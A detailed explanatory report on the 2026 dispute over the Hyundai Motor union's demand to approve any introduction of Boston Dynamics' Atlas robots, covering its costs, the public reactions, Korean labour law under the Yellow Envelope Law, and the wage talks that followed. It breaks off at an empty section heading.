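Payback time also doesn't account for how long the robot lasts. Live in the Future assumes five years, a common figure for industrial equipment, and notes that Atlas has no long operating record to confirm it. On that assumption, a robot bought for 200 million won costs 40 million a year plus 14 million in upkeep. To cover its costs, it would have to do about 42% of one worker's job, or 21% of the work of two people on two shifts. At a price of 435 million won, it would have to do 78% of one worker's job or 39% of two workers' jobs. Supervision, integration and repairs would raise all four percentages, but the figures for two workers are well below 100%.

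The calculation covers only work that Atlas can do. Boston Dynamics' sales sheet lists parts sequencing, machine tending (loading and unloading other machines) and order fulfilment as tasks the robot is ready for. It does not list car assembly, which Hyundai has scheduled for 2030. According to Shin, Goldman Sachs estimated that about 10% of the roughly 90,000 manufacturing workers at Hyundai and Kia (some 9,000 people) work in sequencing and about 40% (some 36,000) in final assembly. If a sequencing worker also spots damaged parts or deals with late deliveries, someone would still have to do that. In October, 최 (2026) wrote in *'로봇 3만대 시대 준비'⋯현대차그룹, 로봇 사업 체계 구체화* that Hyundai still had to prove that the robot was durable, reliable and safe enough for long hours in a factory.

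The union was right that Hyundai would have a strong financial reason to replace people with Atlas in any job the robot can do reliably. That would still be true with two shifts instead of three, and at more than twice the January price if the robot works at close to human speed. A robot that needs constant supervision would save Hyundai nothing, and nobody can tell from these figures how many jobs Atlas will be able to do reliably, or when.

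## How management, the government and the Korean press responded

In the weeks after the January letter, Hyundai Motor's reported statements did not address the demand that no robot be introduced without the union's agreement. On the day of the letter, Yang and Jin reported for Reuters that the company "did not immediately comment". The Korea Times reported the same day that Hyundai said robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid, making work in its factories more efficient overall. Jang Jaehoon had said much the same at CES, and The Asia Business Daily (2026) printed his answer of 5 January below the letter. The Korea Times may also have been repeating this earlier position, which would explain why Reuters had no comment to report.

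This position is about which tasks robots would do, whereas the union's demand was about who would decide. It also does not rule out job losses. Thousands of people at Hyundai and Kia sort parts for a wage, and even if they dislike the work, a robot that takes it over still removes a job. The promise of efficiency is also consistent with the union's charge, since a factory becomes more efficient if it builds the same cars with fewer people.

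A week later, on 29 January, executives presented the results for 2025 to investors. In Hyundai Motor Company's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), neither the executives nor the three analysts who asked questions mention the union or the effect of robots on jobs. Jinsuk Kim of Mirae Securities asked whether humanoids could be in the Georgia plant by September or October. An executive replied that Hyundai planned to run a proof of concept there, a small trial to find out whether the idea works, at the end of 2026. An executive also said that the value of the company's investment in future businesses was now showing in its share price, which the union had also observed in its letter, though less favourably.

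Hyundai's silence about the letter has ordinary explanations. The union had set no deadline, and the company had little to gain from discussing a veto in public before the yearly wage talks. In April, José Muñoz still spoke only in general terms about robots and staffing. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai's Munoz* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that people should not view robots "merely" as a means of reducing the workforce, which leaves room for some reduction.

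### The newsletter of 29 January

On the day of the investor call, the union predicted in another newsletter that Hyundai would "first shift production volumes to overseas plants where robot deployment is possible", in The Asia Business Daily's translation. The union expected Hyundai to then piece together the remaining production in Korea, which would leave some factories there idle. New factories that could take robots, or that Hyundai had automated as far as possible, would replace them.

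The Korea Times' *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era* (2026) reports a more alarming claim from a union statement issued the same day, which is probably the same text. The union said that Hyundai Motor Group had discussed a project called DF247 as a priority at its Global Leaders Forum that month. It described the project as a "dream factory" that would run around the clock with AI robots alone, and said there was "no place for humans anywhere in the plan". It also warned that such factories would eventually hurt every worker in Korea by upsetting the balance between supply and consumption, because people without wages cannot buy what the robots make.

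The union's claim about DF247 is easier to check than the "employment shocks" in its first letter, because it refers to a specific project and meeting. But The Korea Times gives only the union's description of the project, with no reply from the company. Executives can discuss an unmanned factory as a distant goal without approving one, and the published plan for Atlas covers only certain jobs within a factory, not the running of a whole plant. If the union's description is accurate, though, the project is hard to reconcile with Jang's forecast of more jobs.

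Figures from the investor call give some support to the prediction about production. Hyundai planned to raise capital spending by 32% to 9 trillion won in 2026, partly to build more in the United States in response to tariffs. It expected to sell about 4.16 million vehicles worldwide, only some 20,000 more than in 2025, with growth in North America. When total sales are almost flat, a large rise in output in Georgia means that other plants must produce less, though not necessarily Korean ones.

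But figures from the same call show that tariffs were also pushing production strongly in the same direction. Hyundai put their impact in 2025 at 4.1 trillion won. In the fourth quarter alone they cost 1.46 trillion won, about ten times the 140 billion won the company booked at the end of the year for higher labour costs.

The newsletter also exposed a weakness in the union's demand for a veto over robots. The veto would protect members only at plants where the union can enforce it, and would give Hyundai another reason to move production to any country where it can build the same car without anyone's consent. This may be why the union kept complaining about robots and overseas production together. The union's critics soon used the same reasoning against it.

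### President Lee and the "massive cart"

President Lee Jae-myung addressed the dispute that afternoon at a meeting with senior aides. He said a union seemed to have declared that it would keep robots out of the workplace. "But once the massive wagon starts rolling, we cannot stop it," he added, in The Korea Times' translation. He recalled that workers had smashed machines when steam engines arrived because they feared losing their jobs, and concluded that people had to learn new skills and adapt quickly. He did not name the union, but few people doubted that he meant Hyundai Motor's.

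In the president's summary the union opposed robots outright. He left out the condition that it had set.

He also doubted that the union meant what it said. The Asia Business Daily's *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots* (2026) quotes him as calling its opposition part of a "bargaining strategy", while The Korea Times renders the phrase as "overall protest strategy". Either version fits badly with how he used the comparison to machine-breakers, because a union that refuses robots as a bargaining move expects to accept them eventually, on agreed terms, and does not need to be warned that nobody can stop the cart.

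The president was gloomier about the future of work than the union had been in its first letter. He described "dark factories", plants that need no lighting because nobody works in them, where AI robots would make their own decisions and never tire. He said the owners of the means of production would become enormously rich while most people would struggle to find a job. He wanted a serious debate about a "basic society", his name for a state that guarantees everyone a decent minimum. Critics had called him a socialist or a communist when he proposed this as mayor of Seongnam, a city near Seoul.

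The president and the union therefore agreed on much of the problem, including who would profit. But his solutions were retraining and, later on, the welfare state, and in the reported remarks he did not say whether employees should have any influence over when and how robots are introduced.

Preparations for the world he described had barely begun. Lee Hyo-sang reported in the magazine Weekly Kyunghyang on 1 February that the presidential committee on AI strategy was studying very few of the affected occupations. One committee member said that AI might take over the new jobs while people were still retraining for them. In November 2025, Korea's official forum for talks between government, employers and unions had published a paper on AI and the labour market that consisted of 12 unanswered questions, because the talks had not taken place.

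The government was further along in supporting the company's robot business. On 27 February the president spoke at the signing of Hyundai Motor Group's agreement to invest in a "Robotics, Hydrogen and AI City" at Saemangeum, on the west coast. He called the investment "a very bold decision", and The Financial News' *President Lee Thanks Hyundai Motor’s Bold Decision, Vows ‘More Aggressive Government Support’* (2026) reported his promise of more state help. The agreement is partly at odds with the union's portrayal of a company moving abroad, although a new site at Saemangeum does not by itself give workers in Ulsan more cars to build.

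### The reply from the Metal Workers' Union

The KMWU answered the president the same day, asking, "Is the role of the state just to let a rolling cart be?" It said the Hyundai branch had wanted negotiations because it expected Atlas to affect safety, working methods and job security. Others, it said, had distorted this into a "21st-century Luddite movement" in which the union had never engaged. It argued that the president should look after stability, the benefit of the majority and fair distribution, and that he could begin by listening to the union.

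The KMWU's reply was right that the January letter had not called for banning or breaking machines, but it did not mention the letter's demand for a veto.

The KMWU was probably addressing more people than the president. The Asia Business Daily reported that he named the Luddites in his speech, while The Korea Times reported only that he mentioned workers who broke machines. Neither quoted him using the phrase "21st-century", but readers were posting "21st-century Luddites" under news articles about the union. The KMWU's leader continued the argument in April in The Korea Times' *Korea's largest industrial union criticizes employers for shutting workers out* (2026), warning that management always chose productivity over people unless someone forced it to negotiate.

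### Readers' comments and the share price

Lee Hyo-sang described the public reaction to the letter as cold. Some readers wrote that it was only a matter of time before robots replaced the union's members, or that nobody could resist the tide. Another wanted Hyundai to "replace everything with robots and lower car prices", a prospect that Juncheul Jung, Hyundai's head of manufacturing, had already played down at CES. People choose whether to comment, so these comments are a poor guide to what Koreans in general thought.

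Many posts called the Hyundai branch an "aristocratic union". Critics have used this label for years to suggest that its members defend high pay and secure jobs that most Korean workers do not have. The letter may have helped these critics a little. The union had put a worker's pay at 100 million won a year to show how cheap a robot would be, but a reader earning half that could easily take the figure as proof that its members lived well. Their pay affects how much sympathy they can expect, but not whether robots will take their jobs.

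Other readers blamed the union for a fall in Hyundai's share price, which Lee Hyo-sang says began right after the letter. That timing can be checked against the share price record.

| Date | Share price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 308,500 won | CES opened |
| 20 January | about 477,000 won | the day before a 15% jump |
| 21 January | 549,000 won | the day before the letter |
| 23 January | 510,000 won | the first full trading day after the letter |

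The shares lost about 7% in the two trading days after 21 January. The Reuters report, probably the earliest of those with a known time, seems to date from 15:59 on the 22nd, after the Korea Exchange's regular session had ended at 15:30. Investors who learned of the letter from these reports could not react in regular trading until the 23rd. Any loss during the session on the 22nd came before the reports, though someone could have seen the newsletter earlier that day.

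A fall after a one-day jump of 15% is also unremarkable, because some investors sell to take their profits. On 23 January the shares were still nearly 7% above their price three days earlier. They rose again after the results of 29 January, according to RTTNews' *Hyundai Motor Q4 profit down* (2026), although quarterly operating profit had dropped by 40%. The letter may have led some people to sell, but the timing does not show that it caused the fall.

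### The case against the union

In the trade press, 김 of ETNews wrote on the afternoon of the letter that a clash between labour and management would be unavoidable once robots started arriving in earnest. Business papers and columnists went further and told the union that it would lose. The Asia Business Daily's *Beyond Fear and Resistance* reported the condition attached to the union's demand, but left it out when comparing the demand to the Luddites' destruction of machines and resistance to change.

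Korea JoongAng Daily, the English-language sister paper of the conservative JoongAng Ilbo, was more worried about competitors. Its *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant* (2026) called the "hard-line labor union" an obstacle that could stall Hyundai's growth while others moved ahead. Tesla, which has no company-wide union, was testing its Optimus humanoid in a Texas factory. The Chinese company UBTech had placed dozens of robots in plants run by Geely, Volkswagen and Audi and had more than 500 advance orders.

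However, the union had not delayed anything by January 2026. It had no say at the Georgia plant, and Hyundai had set no date for introducing Atlas in Korea. If Hyundai was behind Tesla at that point, the union was not the cause. The article also argues that strong unions in Europe had not blocked humanoids, but its first example is a BMW plant in South Carolina. Its second, a Mercedes-Benz trial in Hungary, did take place in Europe.

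Its better evidence comes from Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. She said that German unions were strong and still supported robots, and that workers who embrace a technology make it more productive. She recommended getting Korean unions "on board". Her advice applies to management as much as to the union, and Hyundai made it harder to follow by announcing its plans at a trade show first.

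Choi Jin-suk (2026) argued from history in *After Atlas*, a column published on 10 February in the business daily Financial News. Choi was kinder to the Luddites than most of the commentary, describing them as proud, skilled workers without trade union rights who broke machines to bargain over jobs and wages. The British government made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent in troops. The unrest lasted six years, but the machines still spread. Choi also cited General Motors, which installed the first industrial robot in 1961 and had fully automated its welding lines by the mid-1970s. Fierce strikes followed, and the company began a long decline.

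Choi concluded that "no union has ever defeated technology" and that factories will move to countries that allow Atlas if Korean labour rules keep it off the line. Not all of Choi's examples support this conclusion. Choi writes that the Luddite revolt helped give rise to trade unions, and that it grew so bitter in large part because the government refused any compromise. Choi also says General Motors failed in its product strategy and above all in labour relations, which is a warning to employers too. Choi ends by calling for serious retraining and redeployment of workers and fewer obstacles to new industries.

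An American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, set out the economic argument most fully. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor’s Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea’s Real AI Challenge* (2026), dated 19 February, makes three main points:

- AI has not caused mass unemployment in Korea. An analysis by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, found no clear sign that it had reduced total employment, and the weak job figures of 2025 came mostly from slumps in construction and manufacturing.
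- Korea's real problem is productivity. An hour of work produces 70% to 75% as much as in the United States, and growth in labour productivity has slowed from over 3% a year in the early 2000s to about 1%.
- Chinese manufacturers combine lower labour costs with heavy automation. Over half of the industrial robots that companies worldwide installed in 2023 went into Chinese factories, and if Korean companies adopt robots slowly, investment will go elsewhere.

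The first point does not apply to the January letter, which was a forecast about robots that had not yet arrived. The second is true of the economy as a whole, but ITIF also cites the Bank of Korea on how far services lag behind manufacturing, and Atlas robots in a car plant would do little for restaurants or shops. ITIF also notes that Korea has 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, more than any other country. Korea's strong unions have therefore not kept robots out of factories in the past. ITIF proposes a regular public count of layoffs and moves between jobs, which Korea lacks and which would help settle the dispute over jobs.

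The third point is the hardest for the union to answer, since the union made the same prediction in its own newsletter. How much it counts against a veto depends on why production moves. If tariffs are moving production to Georgia anyway, giving up the veto would not bring it back, and the union would have given up a bargaining tool for nothing. If savings from robots come to determine where Hyundai builds cars, a permanent refusal could lead to the loss of the Ulsan jobs it was meant to protect. In that case, the union would do better to trade its consent for a promise of work at the Korean plants.

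### Calls for a compromise, and the union's defenders

The Korea Times, a centrist paper, wanted both robots and jobs. Its editorial of 23 January, *Balance tech advancement with job creation*, which the blog post *Balancing between tech and labor* (2026) reprints, said the union had pushed the friction between human and robot labour "squarely into the public eye". Four days later, The Korea Times interviewed two labour scholars at Korea University, who both thought that opposing automation outright was neither realistic nor desirable. (The article also looked at how the coming Yellow Envelope Law might strengthen the unions' hand.)

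Ahn Jong-ki suspected that Hyundai could have deployed the robots on a large scale sooner but chose 2028 to "test the waters" with unions and the public. The remote-controlled prototype at CES suggests a simpler explanation, that Atlas was not ready. Lee Jong-sun said that tens of thousands of young Koreans could not find decent work and that manufacturing still offered some of the best stable jobs. Lee warned that large companies would meet resistance if they looked only at costs, and that the whole country might suffer.

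Lee Sang-heon, who directs employment policy at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, told The Korea Times that the union's stance was a "typical bargaining tactic". According to People Matters, a human-resources news site, he urged unions to concentrate on new skills and new posts for their members, and warned that preserving jobs without meaningful work could harm the prospects of future generations. In Weekly Kyunghyang, Lee Hyo-sang quoted a book in which Lee Sang-heon defended the Luddites, writing that they were fighting "not machines, but poverty" and political indifference. The two positions are compatible, because he wants workers to accept the machines and society to support them while they adapt.

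Weekly Kyunghyang, which belongs to the left-leaning Kyunghyang Shinmun, published the fullest defence of the union. In it, Lee Hyo-sang wrote that the company's supporters and opponents imagined the same future, in which robots enter the factories and replace people. He cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that new technology has not always raised everyone's living standards and that who benefits depends on a society's choices. If Acemoglu is right, the president's image of a cart is misleading, because it suggests that nobody controls the direction of change.

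As evidence of what happens when workers have no say, the article cites a Federation of Korean Trade Unions survey of call centres where AI now takes the first, simple enquiries. Each human agent handled 13.9% fewer calls, but the average call grew from 6.95 to 7.55 minutes as the difficult cases were left to people. Agents therefore spent only about 6% less time on calls, and some reported more paperwork afterwards. Just 1.5% said that their employer had consulted staff about the AI. The survey cannot predict how Atlas would change work in Ulsan, because call-centre software is very different from a robot that carries car parts, but it does suggest that most workers would never get the hearing that the Hyundai union got with one newsletter.

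Song Gwan-cheol of the Korea Labor and Society Institute, who carried out the survey, said the two sides clash so early because companies see a tool that makes work more convenient and think they need not consult anyone, while unions remember tools that seemed trivial at first and later replaced jobs. This is a good reason to start talks before the first robot arrives, as the Hyundai union wanted, but a weaker reason for a veto, and none of the experts the magazine quoted asked for one. They called for consultation, social dialogue and a voice for the people affected. Hyundai could have granted all of this and still brought in Atlas against the union's will.

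## What agreements and law say about consent to new machines

In January the union demanded prior agreement, meaning that a technology stays out of the workplace until the union consents to it. Korean law gives unions no such right over new machines, so the Hyundai branch could get it only from Hyundai, through the collective agreement or a separate deal. Otherwise, it could strike over the robots' effects on its members' jobs and hope that the pressure kept the robots out. The Yellow Envelope Law, which came into force on 10 March 2026, seven weeks after the letter, gave the union more freedom to strike over such effects.

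### Four kinds of right

A union can have anything from a right to be told about a new machine to a right to refuse it.

| Right | What the company must do first | If the union objects |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | tell the union about the robot | the company may go ahead |
| Consultation (*hyeobui*) | hear the union's opinion and discuss it | the company may go ahead |
| Joint decision | win approval from a committee of both sides | it depends on how the committee breaks a deadlock |
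| Consent (*hapui*) | get the union's agreement | the robot stays out |

Requiring a joint decision comes close to requiring the union's consent if each side has half the votes and nobody can break a tie. If a neutral chair or an arbitrator can break it, the decision could go against the union.

A duty to bargain obliges a company to negotiate seriously, but not to accept the union's terms. If the talks fail, the union may strike, but the company may decide to accept a strike in order to introduce the robots.

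The terms the two sides discussed later in 2026 fell short of consent. On 6 July, Edaily's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) reported that they were close to a special pact on subjects from AI to the running of electric-car plants, but its headline uses the word *hyeobui* (consultation). According to iNews24, the August settlement included a promise to share progress on new technology, which on its own is closer to notice.

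### The collective agreement and the charge of bypassing

A consent clause in the collective agreement would be the union's best legal basis for "not a single robot", because the agreement binds Hyundai. The KMWU appealed to that agreement on 29 January, saying that the branch had asked for discussions in line with it and had objected to management bypassing the union. But neither the KMWU's reported reply nor the passages that newspapers quoted from the letter cite a clause. It is therefore unclear from the public statements which of the four rights the agreement gives the union over new machines, and whether that right extends to plants abroad.

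The KMWU's wording weakly suggests a right to consultation rather than consent. A union with a clear right of consent would have had good reason to quote it on the day the president compared its members to machine-breakers. But the KMWU may have deliberately used "discussions" as a mild word for something stronger.

The meaning of the charge also depends on the clause. If Hyundai had promised to inform or consult the union as soon as it planned new technology, it may have broken that promise by presenting Atlas in Las Vegas first. Hyundai could reply that it had announced a start date only for Georgia, so it had no Korean plan to consult the union about. Without such a promise, the complaint would be that Hyundai broke with custom, because management had brought large production changes to the union before and the union had reason to expect the same with Atlas.

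### How Hyundai won consent for earlier changes

One of those changes closely resembles the first job planned for Atlas. In 2020 Hyundai wanted to supply parts to the assembly line at Ulsan Plant 3 in ready-made sets, a method called One-Kit. This needs fewer workers, and some employees had to rotate to other jobs. Woo and Kim wrote in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'* that the union's consent, above all, had made it possible. The union had disliked such job moves because many older members wanted to keep the work they knew until they retired.

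A joint advisory committee on employment had estimated that changes in production technology would inevitably cut about 20% of Hyundai's manufacturing workforce by 2025. The company and the union both accepted that there would be fewer jobs, and agreed to make the cuts as far as possible by not replacing everyone who retired. Kim's *Changing Labor Relations at Hyundai Motor Company Amid Future Cars and COVID-19* reports that a joint committee on employment stability then began a second phase with seven outside advisers, and that both sides presented retraining as a main response.

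In return for accepting new technology, the union proposed in 2020 that Hyundai guarantee total employment by keeping production in Korea at 1.74 million vehicles a year and bringing work back from overseas plants. The union had therefore linked new technology with production abroad by 2020, as it did again in the January 2026 letter.

Conditions favoured a deal more in 2020 than in 2026. Woo and Kim attribute the union's change of position to a sense of crisis, as the pandemic cut car sales and electric cars threatened existing jobs. Union members had test-driven Teslas to assess the competition. In January 2026 Hyundai's shares were at a record high, so management could hardly have argued that the company's survival required sacrifices.

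Hyundai wanted to make electric cars cheaper with hypercasting, which forms the car body in one go instead of welding it together from separate parts. In the yearly negotiations, the union accepted the introduction of hypercasting from 2026 as part of a September 2023 deal that also raised monthly base pay by 111,000 won and promised 800 new technical workers, according to Asia Economy's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement*. In the vote, 58.8% backed the deal. This is poor evidence of what members thought about hypercasting, because they were voting on the whole package, and the newspaper attributed the result to the pay, the hiring and a promise to discuss the retirement age again.

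In 2026, two days after the union secured the right to strike, it reached a larger deal with Hyundai over the reconstruction of Ulsan Plant 1 and a line known as Line 42. Demolition is to begin in September 2027. Herald Business, a Korean business daily, reported that the workers would get priority for places at an electric-car factory and a right to return after the rebuilding. The two sides left compensation for the 40-month shutdown and the transfer of production to later talks. Some union members attacked the deal as "a step back from Kia".

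The union has repeatedly agreed to changes that cut or moved jobs, usually in exchange for protection against dismissal, new hiring or money. That makes it more likely that "no robots without an agreement" was an opening position in a negotiation. These agreements do not establish that the union has a legal veto, because a company may seek consent simply to avoid a stoppage. They also don't show what Hyundai was entitled to do if the union refused, because the union agreed each time.

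### The law at the time of the letter

When the union wrote the letter, the law gave employees a right to be consulted about new machines. The Act on the Promotion of Employees' Participation and Cooperation requires every workplace with 30 or more employees to have a labour-management council, with equal numbers of seats for each side. The council must consult on subjects including new machinery and technology, and the general principles for transfers, retraining and dismissals that result from technical change. Management needs the council's approval on fewer matters, such as basic plans for training, and new machinery is not one of them. Under the act, Hyundai therefore had to discuss a robot with the employees' side before installing it, but did not need their consent.

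Collective bargaining did not help much either. Unions could lawfully strike only over the "determination of working conditions", according to the law firm Yoon & Yang's *National Assembly Passes “Yellow Envelope Act”* (2025). Sohn and Flemer write in *Beginning March 2026*, a briefing for the employment law firm Littler, that the courts and the labour ministry had treated even layoffs as purely managerial decisions, outside the scope of bargaining. A strike against the decision to buy robots would have been even further outside that scope, and Hyundai could have sued over the lost production.

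On 22 January, a strike to enforce the right the union was demanding would not have been clearly lawful. But the National Assembly had passed the amendment the previous August, and both sides knew the rules would change within weeks.

### The Yellow Envelope Law

The law is named after a campaign in which people put small donations into yellow envelopes for workers who owed their employers huge sums after strikes. It amends the Trade Union Act and widens the definition of a labour dispute, so unions may now also bargain and strike over business decisions that affect working conditions and over an employer's clear violation of the collective agreement.

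The rule on violations makes the missing technology clause more important than it was before. If the agreement requires the union's consent and Hyundai installed robots without it, the union might be able to strike over the breach itself. But according to Sohn and Flemer, the rule covers only certain terms of an agreement, and a technology clause may not be among them. The breach must also be clear, which would be hard to show if the clause were vague about what counts as new technology or consent.

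The amendment also limits what a strike can cost a union in court, as Yoon & Yang explain:

- An employer may not claim damages in order to endanger a union's existence or obstruct its activities.
- A union or worker owes nothing for harm that they could not avoid while defending themselves against the employer's unlawful acts.
- Where workers are liable, the court must assess each one's share separately, looking at their role in the union, how far they took part, their wages and how much of the damage they caused.
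- Workers and unions can ask the court to reduce or cancel the sum, and it must then consider their finances and the families they support.

Employers may also waive their claims. In August, Hyundai agreed to drop ten cases for damages and asset seizure over the union's past activities (최, 2026, *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원*). Members who strike over Atlas would still lose pay for the hours they don't work, and the law still allows damages for unlawful strikes, but individual workers now have less reason to fear ruinous damages.

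### What the KMWU asked for in March

The KMWU made AI a main subject of that year's bargaining with 16 large companies, including Hyundai. Asia Economy's *Mass Requests for Collective Bargaining Over 'Managerial Decisions' Threaten Physical AI, M&A* described the union's demands on 12 March, two days after the law took effect. Companies would have to tell the union before they brought AI into work processes or personnel management. If the union asked, the two sides would then jointly assess the effect on jobs and working conditions.

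The national union asked for notice and a joint study, and a company could grant both and still install the machines. This was much less than its Hyundai branch had demanded in January. The national union may have wanted terms that companies as different as carmakers and shipyards could accept.

The same article gives a much harsher account of the Hyundai and Kia unions. It reports that they demanded an immediate halt to all automation that did not guarantee job security, and called on Hyundai to abandon its plan for Atlas. It quotes neither union. Abandoning Atlas would go beyond the January letter. A halt that ends once Hyundai guarantees jobs is close to the letter's demand, but adds job guarantees as a condition.

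### The labour ministry's guidelines

The phrase "business decisions that affect working conditions" could cover nearly everything a company does. In January, labour experts told The Korea Times that the new law clearly covered large automation projects. The labour ministry has since taken a narrower view in its guidelines. Under them, a company may make a business decision alone but has to bargain over layoffs and transfers that result.

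The ministry published a draft in December 2025 and finalized it on 24 February 2026, with changes that made it slightly better for employers. The ministry clarified that only transfers due to restructuring count, not everyday moves between jobs, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026) in *개정 ‘노란봉투법’ 시행령 및 고용노동부 해석지침이 확정되었습니다*.

The arguments continued, and on 3 September, after the summer's strikes at Hyundai, the ministry issued further guidelines that explicitly address AI. *정부 "영업이익 N% 성과급, 파업 대상 아니다"…AI 도입·공장 이전도 경영권 인정* (이, 2026) reported that a decision to adopt AI or automated equipment is outside mandatory bargaining. Shin & Kim's *고용노동부 '경영성과급 등 노동쟁의 대상 시행지침' 발표* (2026) lists the ministry's examples, two of which are relevant to Atlas.

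| Business decision | No duty to bargain | Duty to bargain once staffing changes are concrete |
|---|---|---|
| New technology such as AI | the decision to introduce it | transfers due to restructuring, job security, working hours, safety measures for new ways of working |
| Building or moving a plant | the decision to build or move | transfers to the new plant due to restructuring, changed shifts, help with commuting and moving costs |

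A company must bargain once people can objectively expect jobs to change, for instance because it has announced a staffing plan or is confirmed to be drawing one up. A mere chance of change is not enough. *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나*, by the lawyer 김 (2026), gives the example of AI in a production process that turns three shifts into two. The company must bargain over the change in shifts, though not over the AI itself.

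He also writes that a company does not automatically have to bargain over a union's demand to keep robots out of its factory, which is almost identical to the demand in the January letter. The letter added "without an agreement", but that condition hardly changes the legal position, because the union would still be claiming control over the decision. Hyundai can still discuss such a demand, or even grant it.

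Employers and unions both criticized the September guidelines. The Korea Employers Federation objected that a duty to bargain over transfers caused by new plants or technology could disrupt large investments, according to Financial News' *KEF* (2026). Edaily reported that the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions wanted the ministry to scrap the guidelines, saying they would give companies a pretext to avoid bargaining.

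Shin & Kim doubted that the distinction would achieve much, because business decisions of this kind often lead to restructuring, and the union can then strike and make the decision very hard to carry out. On this view, the ministry has only postponed the conflict. The criticism is fair where a project is certain to eliminate jobs, but the delay still matters, because the company may already have bought the robots and rebuilt the line around them by the time the union can strike.

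The guidelines do not bind the courts either. Seoul Shinmun's editorial *N% 성과급 파업 불가… 혼돈 여전한 ‘노봉법’ 시행지침* (2026) criticised them for having no legal force and leaving the scope of bargaining over AI unclear. Shin & Kim advised companies not to refuse talks merely because a demand conflicts with the guidelines. Refusing to bargain without good reason is an unfair labour practice, and labour commissions and judges will decide what counts as a good reason.

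### Atlas at Ulsan

Suppose Hyundai announced that Atlas would start sorting parts at Ulsan in 2029 but gave no staffing plan. Under the September guidelines, the union could not force the company to bargain over the announcement. The union could ask for consultation in the labour-management council and rely on whatever rights the collective agreement gives it.

If Hyundai planned to move 200 parts sorters to other work as part of a restructuring, it would have to bargain over those moves, job security and working hours. If the talks and state mediation failed, the union could hold a vote and strike lawfully. It could not demand a ban on Atlas, but it could demand so much for the 200 workers that Hyundai dropped or postponed the plan. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the union was already preparing to use a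 strike as leverage for job protections against Atlas.

Hyundai could make this harder by letting robots take over only as people retire. There would then be no layoffs, and perhaps no transfers that anyone could call restructuring. The union would have to argue that a shrinking workforce is itself a matter of job security, and that Hyundai had a concrete plan to shrink it. The union also accepted natural attrition in 2020, so calling the same method an attack on jobs might be awkward.

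The union may be able to bargain sooner over safety. Boston Dynamics is selling Atlas as a robot that can work without a fence, which would change how the people next to it have to work. The ministry lists safety measures for new ways of working among the subjects for bargaining, whether or not anybody loses a job. Even a handful of robots could therefore give the union a right to negotiate precautions, but not a right to keep the robots out.

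The Yellow Envelope Law also widens the definition of an employer to include companies that have real control over the working conditions of another firm's staff. 김 warns that this could include a company whose AI system directly determines a contractor's tasks, methods or hours. If software at Ulsan assigned work to both Atlas and contract workers, Hyundai might have to bargain with the contract workers' union too.

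### Atlas in Georgia

The union has almost no legal way to stop the first Atlas robots. American law governs labour relations at the Georgia plant, the union represents nobody there, and under the Korean guidelines Hyundai alone decides whether to build a plant or introduce a technology. An overseas clause in the collective agreement might give the union a right to information or talks, but only an unusually strong clause would let it veto work in another country.

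The union can do more about the effects in Korea. If Hyundai moved a model from Ulsan to Georgia and planned to transfer the people who built it as part of a restructuring, the union could demand bargaining over the transfers. It would not have to prove that robots were the reason, since a move due entirely to tariffs would also count. The difficulty of telling the two causes apart therefore matters less in law than in the public debate.

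The timing also puts the union at a disadvantage. Under the ministry's test, the Georgia expansion that the letter complained about is not in itself a subject for bargaining. 이 (2026), in *‘N% 성과급’은 빠졌지만… “신기술로 고용변화 땐 쟁의 대상”*, reported that staffing becomes a subject for bargaining when the changes take concrete form. If a plant loses orders slowly and has no plan for its workers, it may not reach that point for a long time.

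### Whether the law slows automation or speeds it up

Before the law took effect, experts told The Korea Times that it might slow the replacement of workers by robots by making it easier for unions to strike over the issue. According to the same article, the law could also speed up automation, because companies might hurry to install robots before the unions gained power, and might later automate more if they came to see employees as too great a legal risk.

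There was no such rush with Atlas, which was not ready for regular factory work before 10 March. The longer-term incentive is more plausible, but it is hard to separate from the savings on wages. If Atlas works at close to human speed, those savings alone quickly cover its cost, and Hyundai would want it even if Korean unions had no new rights. If the robot is slower or more expensive and barely covers its cost, fear of strikes could persuade Hyundai to use it.

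The law is more likely to slow the introduction of Atlas at existing Korean plants, where Hyundai would have to move people out of jobs they already hold. Bargaining takes time, and a strike over a few dozen transfers can stop a whole line. Hyundai can avoid some of this by putting robots into new plants or using them abroad, so the law might delay Atlas in Ulsan without delaying it across the group. Even if Atlas reached Ulsan late, that would be weak evidence that the law had delayed it, since Hyundai had set no date for Korea before the law took effect.

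## From the letter to the strikes of July and August 2026

The union brought a revised version of its January demand to the annual wage talks, which opened on 6 May. Its list of demands included "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", in Lee Min-hyung's translation for The Korea Times. Under that wording, Hyundai could use robots as long as it protected its existing workers, whereas in the letter the union had claimed a say over whether Hyundai could bring them in at all.

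In late June the union still held its older position that it could not accept robots without an agreement between labour and management, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Company Faces Second Failed Mediation, Strike Looms* (2026). In August, however, *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령* (설, 2026) described a demand for mandatory consultation (*hyeobui*) before the company introduced AI or robots. 설 was writing in Korean for the news site iNews24, so translation cannot explain the weaker word this time, though the reporter may have used it loosely.

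The 2026 demands, including the one on AI, followed KMWU guidelines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Approves Strike Vote*. The KMWU's head, Park Sang-man, who once worked on Hyundai's shop floor, told The Korea Times in April that he wanted the law to recognise a union's right to veto or consent to important uses of AI. The model clauses his union was drafting for collective agreements would require less, mainly the notice and joint studies it had already sought in March, plus disclosure of the data and algorithms behind personnel decisions. Park also said that if companies forced the change through, people might have to ask whether a "Luddite-style movement" was needed, although the KMWU had rejected the Luddite label on the Hyundai branch's behalf eleven weeks earlier.

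### The demands and the company's answers

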